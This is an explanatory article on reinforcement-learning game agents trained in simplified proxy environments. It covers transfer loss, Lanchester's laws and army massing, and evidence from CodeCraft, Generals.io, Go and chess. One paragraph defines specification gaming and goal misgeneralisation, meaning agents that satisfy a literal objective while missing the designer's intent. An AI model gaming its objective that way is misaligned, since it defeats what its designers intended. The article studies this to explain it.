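# Game-playing agents trained in simplified environments: when the winning policy is the wrong one for the real game

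## What is a proxy environment?

A proxy environment is a simplified version of a game or task. Designers train an agent in it when the original is too slow, expensive or dangerous to learn in, or when an untrained agent would almost never win. The original, where they want the agent to do well, is the target environment. An agent for the strategy game StarCraft II might practise on a small map with no economy, and a walking robot might practise in a physics simulator. Training rewards the agent only for what happens in the proxy, so the way of playing that scores best there can be wasteful or lose in the target.

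### How an agent learns to play

Many of the best-known game-playing agents learned by reinforcement learning, which amounts to trial and error with a score and doesn't require anyone to show the agent good moves. At each step, the agent observes the state of the game, or whatever part of it the rules let it see, and chooses an action. The game then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward, which may be zero for long stretches. An episode is one run of the game from its start to its end or a time limit. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it observes. To improve the policy, the training program runs many episodes and raises the probability of actions that led to more reward than expected.

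OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions of the five-a-side battle game Dota 2 in 2019, gives an idea of the scale. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021) report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that an episode ran to about 20,000 steps. At each step, the policy took in about 16,000 numbers and chose among 8,000 to 80,000 actions. The policy was a neural network with about 159 million adjustable parameters.

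What the agent learns to maximise is the return, the sum of the rewards over an episode. Designers often shrink later rewards by a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 written γ (gamma):

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

With a discount factor γ of 1, a win counts the same whenever it comes. With γ = 0.99, a win worth 1 point counts for about 0.37 if it is 100 steps away and 0.13 if 200 steps away. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the discount factor as the value of time. In a game that rewards only winning, it may be the only thing that makes a fast win better than a slow one.

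An agent training for a game with two or more sides also needs opponents, which usually come from self-play. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines self-play as interaction with copies or past versions of oneself. OpenAI Five, for example, played its latest version in 80% of training games and older versions in the other 20%. Self-play makes opponents easy to obtain and keeps them at roughly the right strength throughout training, but the agent may never train against the people it will eventually play.

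### Target, proxy and transfer loss

An environment is a proxy only in relation to another environment. *Two-Bridge* (Panda, Ambadkar and colleagues, 2026) presents a cut-down StarCraft II in which five soldiers face three, five or eight enemies on a map divided by a cliff with two bridges across it. The agent wins by reaching a beacon or killing every enemy. This environment is a proxy if the goal is an agent that plays full StarCraft II, but it is the target if the goal is only to compare learning algorithms on a task of middling difficulty, which is the paper's intended use for it.

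The cost of training in a proxy has a simple formula. Write $J_T(\pi)$ for the return that a policy π earns on average in the target, $\pi_T^*$ for the best policy in the target, and $\pi_P^*$ for the best policy in the proxy. Then

$$\text{transfer loss} = J_T(\pi_T^*) - J_T(\pi_P^*).$$

Both terms are returns in the target. The proxy enters only by deciding which policy the designer ends up with.

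Suppose a delivery game gives a reward of −1 for every minute a parcel is on the road. The agent can choose between two routes, and the practice map has no traffic.

| Route | Practice map | Real map |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Long | 12 minutes | 13 minutes |

An agent that learns perfectly on the practice map takes the short route. On the real map, the short route earns −18 and the long route earns −13, so the transfer loss is −13 − (−18) = 5 minutes per delivery. More training on the practice map will not help, because the short route is the best one on that map.

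The transfer loss is smaller than the drop in score that the designer would notice on the first real day. Deliveries that took 10 minutes now take 18, but 3 of the 8 extra minutes come from traffic that no choice of route avoids, since even the best route now takes 13 minutes instead of 10. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Relative Policy-Transition Optimization for Fast Policy Transfer*, use the term dynamics-induced gap for a difference like the 8 minutes, where the same policy is scored under two sets of rules. This gap is easy to measure, but it is the wrong number for judging the policy. If traffic had added 8 minutes to both routes, the score would have dropped just as far, but the transfer loss would have been zero because the short route would still have been faster, at 18 minutes to 20. A crude proxy therefore does no harm as long as it ranks the right policy first. When two policies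 are close, even a small error in the proxy can reverse their order and lead the designer to choose the worse one.

If both routes took 10 minutes in the proxy, it would have two best policies, and the loss would be 0 or 5 depending on which one the agent learned. Such ties are common in games that reward only winning and do not discount, because a quick win and a slow one score the same. This is one reason an agent can learn to gather its whole army before every attack.

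Robotics has its own name for nearly the same quantity. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, define the sim-to-real gap as the value of the best real-world policy minus the real-world value of the policy that came out of the simulator, and Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, use the same formula. The difference is that their gap applies to whatever policy training delivered, good or bad, whereas transfer loss assumes that training found the proxy's best policy and so isolates the fault of the proxy. Both are cases of regret, the general term for the best achievable return in an environment minus the return the agent gets there. (The similar phrase "environment proxy" means something else in Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*: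 the part of its knowledge about the world that an agent gives priority to keeping.)

Real training rarely finds the best policy, so an agent trained in a simpler proxy can sometimes do better in the target than one trained there directly. *The Indoor-Training Effect* (2024) compares agents trained in the ordinary version of an Atari game with agents trained in an altered version, and tests both in the altered one. In several of the 60 variants, the agent trained in the ordinary game did better. This does not contradict the formula above, in which transfer loss can never be negative, because the trained agents need not have found the best policies.

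### How a proxy can differ from its target

There are six main places where the two can come apart.

- The reward or win condition. Designers usually train agents for the dungeon game NetHack on the in-game score instead of on finishing the game, as Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, explain.
- The rules of motion and combat. Two-Bridge has no resources to gather, no buildings and only one type of unit.
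- The maps and starting positions. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on levels where a coin always lay at the far right, then tested it on levels where the coin could be anywhere.
- The time limit or discount factor. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, trained an agent on 25-step episodes of a small grid game and tested it on episodes of 200 steps.
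- The actions and observations allowed. Two-Bridge removes the fog that hides distant enemies in StarCraft II, and it cuts each soldier's choices to standing still, moving in one of eight directions or attacking a particular enemy.
- The other players. The enemies in Two-Bridge stand still until something provokes them, which is not how people play StarCraft.

A proxy can differ from the real game in all of these ways at once, as Two-Bridge does. Some differences, such as those in the reward, are harder to notice than a missing building. Two-Bridge gives 25 points for reaching the beacon and 10 for wiping out the enemy. Panda and colleagues chose those weights because the beacon gives an agent less feedback to learn from along the way. They had no reason to think that reaching a beacon is worth two and a half victories in StarCraft, but an agent cannot tell whether a weight is there to make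 learning easier or to express what the designer cares about.

### Why designers simplify

An agent often can't learn from a reward for the true objective alone, because it achieves that objective too rarely to find out which actions help. Winning NetHack means descending through a dungeon, fetching an amulet and carrying it back out. A program can easily detect a win, but wins are so rare that, as Dharna and colleagues note, rewarding them alone gives an agent no usable signal. Designers therefore add rewards for intermediate progress, a practice known as reward shaping. Berner and colleagues wanted the policy most likely to beat professional players, but their training reward also counted things like deaths and collected resources, and they report that these extra signals were important to successful training.

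The other big reason to simplify a game is to save computation and engineering work. OpenAI Five trained for ten months. Panda and colleagues cite an estimate that reproducing AlphaStar, the DeepMind agent that reached Grandmaster level at StarCraft II, would take more than a trillion steps of play. Their own agents train for 10 million steps, a hundred thousand times fewer. Some simplifications directly reduce computation. Berner and colleagues gave OpenAI Five tables of numbers instead of screen images, partly because drawing every frame would have multiplied the computation many times. Other simplifications mostly save engineering work. OpenAI Five supported 17 of Dota 2's 117 characters, and the team left out a few items that let a player control several units at once because they would have complicated the code.

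Outside games, an untrained agent's mistakes in the target environment may be unacceptable. Xu and colleagues point to robots and road traffic, where data is slow and expensive to collect and safety limits how freely an agent can experiment. Chen and colleagues add healthcare. By comparison, AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program for the board game Go, played 4.9 million games against itself in three days.

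None of this guarantees a large loss. OpenAI Five had practised only against itself when OpenAI opened it to the public for four days, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. A perfect player could have won at most another 0.6%. Nearly half of the wins were games that the humans abandoned, but leaving those out only raises the figure to about 1%. (The missing characters and items cost nothing here, because the public games left them out as well.)

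### Bad play, misplaced play and odd play

An agent may seem to play badly because training failed, because training succeeded on the wrong game, or because the person watching has not understood the agent's move.

If training failed, the policy performs badly in the proxy itself. A delivery agent that takes the 12-minute route on the practice map has not finished learning, and more practice should fix that. But this agent would do better on the real map before the extra practice than after it, so a half-trained agent is a poor basis for conclusions about the proxy.

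If training succeeded on the wrong game, the policy does well in the proxy but badly in the target. The agent that takes the short route into traffic has perfect practice scores, so the problem won't appear in its training records. Detecting it requires measuring the agent's return on the real map and comparing that with what another policy could achieve there.

A policy may also be good in both the simplified environment and the real game and only look wrong. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in a match that *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) treats as a landmark in the history of AI. In the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line in a position where every student learns to use only the third or fourth. David Silver, who worked on the program, recalls in Dharna and colleagues' collection that Go players thought the operator might have made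 a mistake, but the move helped AlphaGo win. The poker program Libratus, which beat strong players in 2017, sometimes bet around $10,000 into a pot of $100 or $200. Those players had avoided such bets because they associated them with weak players.

How natural or odd a policy looks is therefore poor evidence of whether it is good at the target game, and whether it is good can depend on the opponents. Diplodocus, an agent Meta built for a version of the board game Diplomacy without negotiation, tended to play Germany as a naval power. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player, calls this nearly all-or-nothing because it leaves Germany's western border weak and works only if France does not attack. Most French players did not attack, so the odd-looking policy was good against them, but it might not have been against people who had studied the agent's games.

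AI safety research has names for two ways an agent can do well in training and still do the wrong thing. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving what the designer intended. Shah and colleagues and Langosco and colleagues use the term "goal misgeneralisation" for cases where an agent keeps its capabilities in a new environment but uses them to pursue a goal the designer did not intend. The delivery agent does not fit either definition well, because its reward, fewer minutes on the road, is exactly what the designer wanted, and the only flaw in its training was the traffic.

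## Why would an agent gather its whole army before attacking?

Gathering units into one large force before attacking is usually called massing, and agents often do it because it works. When every unit can shoot at every enemy, ten units fighting together can win a battle that the same ten would lose if they arrived in two groups. But massing takes time, and the enemy can use that time to grow. If the enemy in the practice game never grows, waiting has no downside there, and an agent can learn to wait much longer than it should in the real game. Trained agents have massed in several games, apparently for different reasons.

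### Lanchester's square law

The standard argument for massing comes from Frederick Lanchester, who published a pair of equations for battles in 1916. Write A for the number of units in the agent's army and B for the number in the enemy's. Each of the agent's units destroys a enemy units per minute, and each enemy unit destroys b of the agent's. Each army then shrinks in proportion to the size of the other:

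$$\frac{dA}{dt} = -bB, \qquad \frac{dB}{dt} = -aA.$$

To find the winner, MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, divides one equation by the other, which removes time:

$$\frac{dA}{dB} = \frac{bB}{aA}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad aA\,dA = bB\,dB.$$

Integrating both sides gives

$$aA^2 - bB^2 = \text{constant}.$$

This quantity keeps its starting value for the whole battle. If it starts out positive, A can never reach zero, so the agent wins. The battle ends when B = 0, which leaves

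$$\text{survivors} = \sqrt{A_0^2 - \tfrac{b}{a}B_0^2},$$

where A₀ and B₀ are the starting numbers. This is the square law: an army's strength is the quality of its units times the square of their number. Numbers count twice because an extra unit adds firepower and also gives the enemy one more thing to destroy. In MacKay's example, an army with twice as many units beats an enemy whose units are three times as effective, by 4 to 3.

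If all units are equally good, ten against eight leaves √(100 − 64) = 6 survivors. If the agent instead sends the ten in two groups of five, the first group meets all eight enemies and dies, leaving √(64 − 25) ≈ 6.2 enemies. The second group fights those and dies too, leaving about 3.7. In general, splitting an army into N equal groups that fight one after another divides its strength by N. Here the strength falls from 100 to 50, below the enemy's 64.

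The law needs strong assumptions. Every unit can hit any enemy from the start and picks a new target the moment the old one dies. The units on each side are identical and fight at full effectiveness until they die. No unit retreats, hides or arrives late.

The square law depends on how units hit each other. If both sides fire blindly into an area, a crowded enemy is easier to hit, and with equal units the constant quantity is A − B instead. Massing gains nothing under this linear law. Ten units that attack eight together end with two survivors. Two groups of five that attack in turn also end with two, because the first group kills five enemies before it dies and the second kills the other three.

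*A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (Cangiotti, Capolli and Sensi, 2021) states both laws as theorems. It also points out a defect in the aimed-fire equations: if they are run past the end of the battle, the losing army's size becomes negative and the winning army starts to grow. The formula for survivors therefore holds only until one side reaches zero.

### When does waiting pay?

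Lanchester's two equations leave out production. The simplest way to add it is to let both sides build units between turns and assume that the battle is too short for new units to arrive. The agent has ten units and gains one a turn, and the enemy has eight. The table shows how many units the agent has left after the battle.

| Turns waited | Enemy never grows | Enemy gains 1 a turn | Enemy gains 2 a turn |
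|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 7.5 | 6.3 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 8.9 | 6.6 | 0 (both armies die) |
| 3 | 10.2 | 6.9 | 0 (defeat) |
| 4 | 11.5 | 7.2 | 0 (defeat) |

If the practice enemy never grows, an agent that waits four turns before attacking nearly doubles its survivors, from 6 to about 11.5. But after the same wait against a real enemy that gains two units a turn, the agent attacks 16 units with 14 and loses them all, when it would have won by attacking at once.

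Suppose the reward is the number of survivors and the agent may wait at most four turns. The best policy in the practice game waits all four. In the real game, that policy leaves no survivors, while the best policy attacks immediately and leaves 6, so the transfer loss is 6 − 0 = 6.

Rewarding only the win usually doesn't remove the problem, because most real games involve some luck, and a bigger army then wins more often. An agent with no reason to hurry will therefore tend to wait, even when it gets no reward for survivors. The practice game's equations have no luck in them, so there ten units beat eight whether they wait or not.

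The general condition is easy to work out. Let the agent gain p units a turn and the enemy q, with equal unit quality. Waiting T turns changes the difference between the two squares by

$$T\left[\,2(Ap - Bq) + (p^2 - q^2)\,T\,\right],$$

so waiting leaves more survivors whenever the part in square brackets is positive. For a short wait, that comes down to

$$Ap > Bq.$$

(If the units differ in quality, the condition becomes aAp > bBq.) A new unit helps the larger side more. This is why waiting helps in the middle column of the table, where both sides grow at the same rate and the agent's lead stays at two. For a very short wait, the agent breaks even if the enemy gains 1.25 units a turn; for a four-turn wait, the figure is about 1.16. A designer who gets the enemy's growth wrong by a fraction of a unit per turn can therefore turn the best timing into a bad one. Under the linear law, the condition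 is just p > q.

The gain p can also come from existing units walking to a meeting point, rather than from factories, which is closer to what massing usually means. Suppose the enemy has eight units and the agent has ten, but five of the agent's are two turns away. If the agent attacks now with the other five, it loses. If it waits two turns, it wins if the enemy gains no units, both armies are destroyed if the enemy gains one unit a turn, and the agent loses if the enemy gains two a turn.

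In Two-Bridge, the cut-down StarCraft II, waiting is safe by design because the passive enemies build nothing. An agent can use as much of the time limit as it needs to collect its five soldiers. Training there would not teach it that the same patience is harmful in the full game.

### Does the law hold in StarCraft?

Uriarte and Ontañón (2016), in *Combat Models for RTS Games*, tested the square law on the original StarCraft. They extracted fights from 600 replays of professional players and kept 6,066 in which one army destroyed the other. These fights had 9.4 units on average. They calculated each army's effectiveness from the game's own figures for damage and health, then used the law to predict the winner from the starting armies alone. The predictions were right 94.1% of the time. On the fights that a detailed simulator called SparCraft could handle, the law was right 94.5% of the time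 and the best version of the simulator 88.0%. Uriarte and Ontañón suspect that the simulator did worse because its units follow fixed scripts, unlike human players.

This result is weaker evidence for the square law than it seems. With equal units, the square law and the linear law both predict that the larger army wins, so picking winners is an easy test for either. One of the rival formulas adds up each side's units, weighted by their damage and the square root of their health, without squaring the number of units, and it was right 92.1% of the time. Squaring therefore improved the prediction in about one fight in fifty.

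Predicting the survivors is harder. The best version of the square law scored 0.91 out of 1, so its predictions were off by about 9% of the units that started the fight. It did worse when both armies mixed several types of unit.

The bigger caveat is that the law does well on the fights counted, which meet its assumptions but are a small minority. Only about 8% of the fights in the replays ended with an army destroyed. About two thirds were recorded as ending because new units joined, and most of the rest because the shooting stopped. The basic equations leave out reinforcement, which is normal in StarCraft and determines whether waiting is worthwhile.

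The law fits real wars less well. MacKay reports only partial success in fitting it to battles such as Kursk and the Ardennes. One analysis he cites, covering a range of battles, implies an exponent of about 0.7 instead of 2, which, taken literally, would mean that splitting an army helps. His impression is that good records tend to describe a series of small engagements rather than the single huge mêlée that the equations assume. Video games match the equations more closely because their units shoot at fixed rates and don't panic.

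*Using Lanchester Attrition Laws for Combat Prediction in StarCraft* (Stanescu, Barriga and Buro, 2015) describes a StarCraft bot that used a version of the law to decide whether to attack or retreat. Against top bots from a 2014 competition, the bot won more often with this prediction than with simulated battles. In the example above, ten units would beat eight on every map, but to decide whether to attack now or wait for a better fight, the agent also needs to know how fast the enemy grows.

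### CodeCraft: waiting outside the enemy's range

Winter's *Mastering Real-Time Strategy Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes agents trained to play CodeCraft, a small strategy game Winter designed. The agents were not given the formula. Each player starts with a mothership, a large drone that can fight, mine and build other drones, and wins by destroying every enemy drone. The agents learned by self-play, mostly from a reward for holding a larger share of the total value of drones on the map, plus a bonus for winning.

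After 10 million of 125 million training samples, one policy was already grouping its drones, retreating when outnumbered and attacking motherships only once it had a large enough advantage. Fully trained policies stopped just outside the enemy mothership's weapon range, waited for reinforcements and then attacked together.

This looks like the square law. A mothership carries three missile launchers and a shield, and drones that arrive one at a time each face all of these alone. The agents lose no units by waiting out of range, although waiting gives the mothership time to build more. In general, the agents played very aggressively and favoured fast drones. They spread out to scout when they could see no enemy, and gathered only for a particular kind of target before going back to hunting.

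Winter tested the policies against two scripted bots. The policies won between 90% and 98% of games against Replicator, which invests in its economy and then attacks with swarms of small drones. Replicator was handicapped in these games because it could act only on every tenth tick of the game clock, whereas Winter had tuned it to act on every tick. The policies won about 70% of games against Destroyer, which scouts with cheap, fast drones and then sends in heavy ones.

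Many of the losses to Destroyer came from bad luck in finding minerals at the start. Others came from differences between these games and the training games. To keep the set of actions small, Winter had made the agents' drones shoot automatically at the nearest enemy. Both sides had this restriction in self-play, so a damaged drone was safe once it moved a little way behind its side's other drones. Destroyer can choose its targets, and it kept shooting at the damaged drones after they pulled back.

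The other habit was to go to the place where an enemy was last seen and stay there. Against copies of itself, an agent doing this usually ran into the enemy's army, which was doing the same. Against Destroyer, it sometimes sent its whole army after a scout that had long gone, while Destroyer's main force killed the agent's undefended mothership. An army gathered in one place can't fight anywhere else. Lanchester's equations leave out this drawback of massing because in them the two armies are always in the same place.

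Winter was also surprised that the policies almost never invested in their economy and instead attacked immediately. Winter suggests that training may have failed to find the slower strategies, or that CodeCraft may be badly balanced, so that slower strategies really are worse, but doesn't choose between the two explanations. When an agent waits too long, it is just as unclear whether training failed to find faster strategies or the environment makes them worse.

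### Generals.io: gather, attack, lose to a good defence

Generals.io is a browser game with thousands of players. Two players each start with a base, called a general, on a grid of cells, and the first to capture the other's general wins. The general produces one unit every other turn, and each ordinary cell a player owns gains one unit every 50 turns. On each turn, a player can move one stack of units by one cell. Most of the map is hidden.

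An agent gathers its army because it can make only one move a turn. Ten units in a single stack need 20 moves to cover 20 cells, while the same units in two stacks need 40. Lanchester's square law gives no reason to mass here, because combat is subtraction. Ten units attacking a cell with eight defenders have two survivors, whether they arrive together or as two stacks of five, one after the other.

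Gathering also slows expansion, because moves that collect units do not claim land. A player with 30 cells and a general gains 55 units every 50 turns. An opponent who starts with the same land and spends those turns claiming 20 more cells will gain 75 in the next round. The opponent can also detect the gathering, since a public scoreboard shows each side's total army and land.

Straka and Schmid trained the first strong learning agent for this game (*Artificial Generals Intelligence*, 2025). They had a network imitate moves from 16,320 human games, each with at least one highly rated player, and then improved it through self-play with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The agent soon settled into one style, gathering army and attacking most of the time. With this style, it beat the imitation-only version in 68.8% of games. *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement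 learning* (Straka, 2026) reports that the style also lifted the agent from around the top 150 on the public ladder to the top 100. But experienced players who defended well could hold off the attack and win later with the advantage they had built up.

Straka and Schmid then added reward shaping, which gave the agent small extra rewards whenever it gained land, army or castles relative to its opponent. (Castles are neutral cells that cost 40 to 50 units to capture and then produce units, as a general does.) They used a form of shaping that in theory leaves the best policies unchanged. The shaped agent expanded more, took fewer risks and beat the unshaped one in 71.9% of 2,000 games. After also training against a small pool of its past versions, the agent reached the top 25, but it won only about 10% of its games against the best humans.

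The win-or-lose reward was probably not too crude, since the next agent succeeded with it and didn't need to be told about land and castles. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, went back to rewarding only the result, with no discount, and used no shaping, human games or pool of past opponents. Their agent learned from scratch by playing its current self for seven days on four graphics processors. Over two months on the public ladder, it ranked first in all ten weekly standings. It beat the two highest-rated humans by 189 games to 67 and by 32 to 18. It also beat the 2025 agent by 22 games to 1, and the one loss was due to a dropped connection.

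The main change was the amount of practice. The 2025 agent learned from about 143 million samples of play, while the new training run, which used a much faster simulator, comes to about 40 billion turns. The network and several details of the training method had also changed, so the comparison does not prove that practice alone made the difference. It does show that rewarding only wins and losses is enough to produce a policy that the best defenders cannot reliably stop.

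Shaping still helped when practice was short. Straka and colleagues trained eight agents on a smaller board, four with shaping and four without, and changed nothing else. After 24 hours the shaped agents were about 150 points ahead on the Elo scale and won 75% of direct games. After 48 hours the lead was down to about 90 points and 65% of games, and it had become very uneven. In two of the four matched pairs the agents were level, and in the other two the shaped agent was still far ahead. Straka and colleagues expect the gap to keep shrinking with more training, but they did not run this comparison for longer. (Straka's web account describes an older test in which shaping eventually made the agent worse. The later test, with matched pairs, did not find that.)

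### A wargame with "mass" and "economy of force"

*Artificial intelligence (AI)–enabled wargaming agent training* (Rinuado, Leonard and Morey, 2024) is one more report of massing, but it offers much less evidence. It describes agents trained in a naval wargame at the US Army's Engineer Research and Development Center. According to the abstract, their play showed signs of two traditional principles of war: mass, which means concentrating force where it will decide the outcome, and economy of force, which means using as little as possible everywhere else.

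The abstract gives no counts, no definition of mass and no comparison with agents that fought differently. An officer who knows the principles of war will recognise them in a lot of behaviour, including some that has other causes. The report is reasonable evidence that massing can appear without anyone programming it in, which CodeCraft had already shown more clearly. It is not evidence that massing was the right choice in that wargame, let alone in a real naval battle.

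### Good strategy, bad proxy or unfinished training?

Gathering the whole army before attacking may be the right policy in the real game, or right only in the simplified one. It may also be a sign that training stopped at a local optimum, where no small change improves the policy but a very different policy would do better. Two measurements would distinguish these three possibilities.

| Explanation of the massing | Does some other policy do better in the proxy? | Does some other policy do better in the target? |
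|---|---|---|
| Right in the target too | No | No |
| Artefact of the proxy | No | Yes |
| Local optimum | Yes | Usually yes |

Straka blames a local optimum for the 2025 Generals.io agent's behavior. Attacking worked well enough that each small update led back to it, and the agent explored too little to discover slower ways to win. More training might have helped it escape, but computing power was limited and reward shaping needed less of it.

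The match results support this. An agent that plays a copy of itself wins half the time, but the shaped agent, under the same rules, beat the unshaped agent 71.9% of the time. So there was a much better way to play against the opponent the unshaped agent was practising against, and the unshaped agent had not learned it in training. It had not mastered its own practice game, which puts it in the bottom row of the table.

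Straka also trained several agents with different weights on land, army and castles. One expanded harder, another hoarded army and another went for castles. If the shaping leaves the best policies unchanged, it is more likely that some runs stopped short of a best policy than that all of them reached different, equally good ones. The agent that hoarded army also shows how easily a designer can cause massing by accident, with a weight meant only to speed up learning.

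I would put less trust in the details of Straka's story than in its outline.

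## When is a slow win inefficient?

A slow win is inefficient only if the objective favors winning sooner. With a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and no discount, an agent earns the same return however long it takes to win and however many units it has left. Someone who watches the agent and calls its play wasteful is applying a different objective. If the designer shares that objective, the play is wasteful, and the reward is wrong because it leaves that objective out.

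### A fast attack and a slow one

Suppose an agent can choose between a fast attack that wins 75% of games and a slow plan that wins 95%. For simplicity, assume every game ends at step 100 with the fast attack and at step 200 with the slow plan, win or lose. The average result is then 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 for the fast attack and 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 for the slow plan.

| Objective | Fast attack | Slow attack | Better plan |
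|---|---|---|---|
| Result only, γ = 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | Slow |
| Result only, γ = 0.99 | 0.5 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18 | 0.9 × 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.12 | Fast |
| Result minus 0.005 a step, γ = 1 | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 | Fast |

Each plan's win rate is the same in every row, and only the objective changes. The plans' ranking reverses at a discount factor of about 0.994, or at a penalty of 0.004 per step.

A mismatch can cause a loss in either direction. If the true objective penalizes each step by 0.005 but the designer trains with only a win-or-lose reward, the agent learns the slow attack, and the transfer loss is 0 − (−0.1) = 0.1. If the designer cares only about winning but trains with γ = 0.99, perhaps because it makes learning easier, the agent learns the fast attack, and the transfer loss is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, four times as large.

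### Stalling and rushing in Generals.io

A discount and a penalty per step both favour quick wins, but they have opposite effects on an agent that expects to lose. With a discount factor of 0.99, a loss counts for −0.37 at step 100 and only −0.13 at step 200, so the agent gains by delaying it. With a penalty of 0.005 per step instead, the same losses total −1.5 and −2, so the agent gains by losing quickly.

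An agent that discounts future rewards can even prefer delaying a certain loss to taking a chance of winning. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and the agent is behind. It can try a gamble that works 20% of the time and decides the game in 10 steps, or defend for 200 steps and then lose for certain. Without a discount, the gamble is worth −0.6 and the defence −1, so the agent should gamble. With γ = 0.99, the gamble is worth −0.54 and the defence −0.13, so the agent defends.

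*Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* reports this behaviour in the game where agents had learned to gather and attack. When losing, a discounted agent stalled instead of attempting a risky comeback. When winning, it rushed to collect the +1 and took risks that let its opponent recover. With γ = 1, the agent kept fighting in lost positions and finished won games safely. The evidence is thin, since the paper mentions this only in a list of training settings and gives no match results for different discounts. But both habits follow from the arithmetic of discounting, and self-play games, which averaged about 730 turns, were long enough for it to matter. A win 730 turns away counts for less than a thousandth of a point at γ = 0.99 and less than half a point at γ = 0.999.

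Time still mattered with γ set to 1, because Straka and colleagues stopped any training game that reached 2,048 turns and gave both players 0. A player who was sure to lose could therefore gain a full point by holding out until the cutoff. Most games probably ended too early for this to matter much.

### Points that no longer matter in Go

Go players count territory at the end, so a wasteful win shows in the score. In May 2017, AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top player, by half a point, the smallest possible margin. *'AlphaGo' AI Scores Narrow Win Against Ke Jie, World's Top 'Go' Player*, from Tom's Hardware, reports DeepMind's Demis Hassabis explaining that AlphaGo aims to win, regardless of the margin.

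A model from Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, helps to explain why such programs give points away. SAI is a program for Go on a small 9×9 board. It estimates the chance of winning, p, from the expected final margin, m:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta m}}$$

Here β measures how certain the margin is. With β = 1, giving up a point when one point ahead cuts a player's chance of winning from 73% to 50%, while giving up a point when ten ahead cuts it from 99.995% to 99.988%. An agent that learns only from wins and losses gets almost no feedback on the second mistake. Straka and colleagues saved time by training their program only on the quarter of moves where the outcome differed most from its prediction, which excluded many positions from games that were already decided.

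Morandin and colleagues compared SAI with Leela Zero, an open-source reimplementation of AlphaGo Zero that learns only from the result. Leela Zero's average margin was 6.3 points and SAI's was 16.0. Leela Zero played no suboptimal moves in 55% of its games, while SAI played none in 90%.

Play can also deteriorate when a program is losing. *Wishful Thinking* (Kierulf, 2016) describes AlphaGo's defeat in its fourth game against Lee Sedol. After its chance of winning dropped, AlphaGo made threats that Lee could easily answer and that only lost it points.

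### Why not reward the margin?

Rewarding the margin of points instead of the win, the obvious remedy, can favour a bad gamble, as *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) points out. Suppose a safe move wins by half a point 95% of the time and otherwise loses by half a point. Its average margin is 0.45. A wild move that wins by 30 points 40% of the time and otherwise loses by 10 has an average margin of 6. An agent rewarded for its margin would choose the wild move and lose most of its games.

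In *Leela Zero Score*, Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022) trained a version of Leela Zero on the score difference in 9×9 Go. They stopped after 1.4 million self-play games, when it was no longer improving. The program won 48% of its games against a SAI network with an Elo rating of about 3,000, but only 15.5% against one rated about 3,500. Carlo Metta, a strong amateur and one of the co-authors, beat it 14–1, although it had a clear advantage in several of those games. In balanced positions, it repeatedly tried to extend its lead when it could have settled for a narrow win, and lost as a result. This is the kind of mistake that the averaging argument predicts, though a single training run does not prove that margin rewards must fail.

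Rewarding a score can also make an agent slower to win. *StarCraft II* keeps a running score, which *On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft* (2018) tried as a reward. The agent could miss its best opportunity to win by improving its score instead of attacking the enemy base.

In some games, playing for a larger score margin works better than playing only to win. *On the Evolution of the MCTS Upper Confidence Bounds for Trees* (2021) compares two search programs for Carcassonne, a board game about laying tiles. One searched for moves that led to wins, and the other for moves that led to a larger score difference. The second program won 45 of 50 games when it moved first and 48 of 50 when it moved second. The programs chose moves using only 400 simulations, so the score may have separated moves that a win or loss could not.

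Later Go programs combine the two goals. KataGo, the program in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), gets +1 or −1 for the result and a smaller, bounded bonus for the score. The bonus had a weight of 0.5 at first and 0.4 after two days of training. KataGo measures the bonus relative to the score it currently expects, so a point still counts when the program is far ahead. The bonus was meant to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games and playing handicap games.

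SAI can evaluate a position as if the score were closer than it is, so that extra points again affect its estimated chance of winning. When SAI did this all the time, it won by more but won less often against strong opponents. Morandin and colleagues then allowed it only when SAI's estimated chance of winning was above 70%. In games between equally strong networks, their greediest setting raised the average winning margin from 11.1 to 17.0 points for Black and from 8.9 to 17.1 for White. Black's win rate had been 30.0% and stayed above 26%, while White's had been 69.2% and stayed at 60% or more. Playing for extra points therefore had little effect on how often Black won, but it may have lost White as many as nine games in a hundred.

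### Leela Chess Zero in won endgames

Leela Chess Zero, or Lc0, is a chess program that learned from self-play in the style of AlphaGo Zero. In 2020 its endgames had a reputation for being strong but ugly. In *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?*, OliverBr describes it giving away pieces for nothing in won endgames, then playing well and winning only when the fifty-move rule was about to apply. This rule lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, so delay put the win at risk only near that limit.

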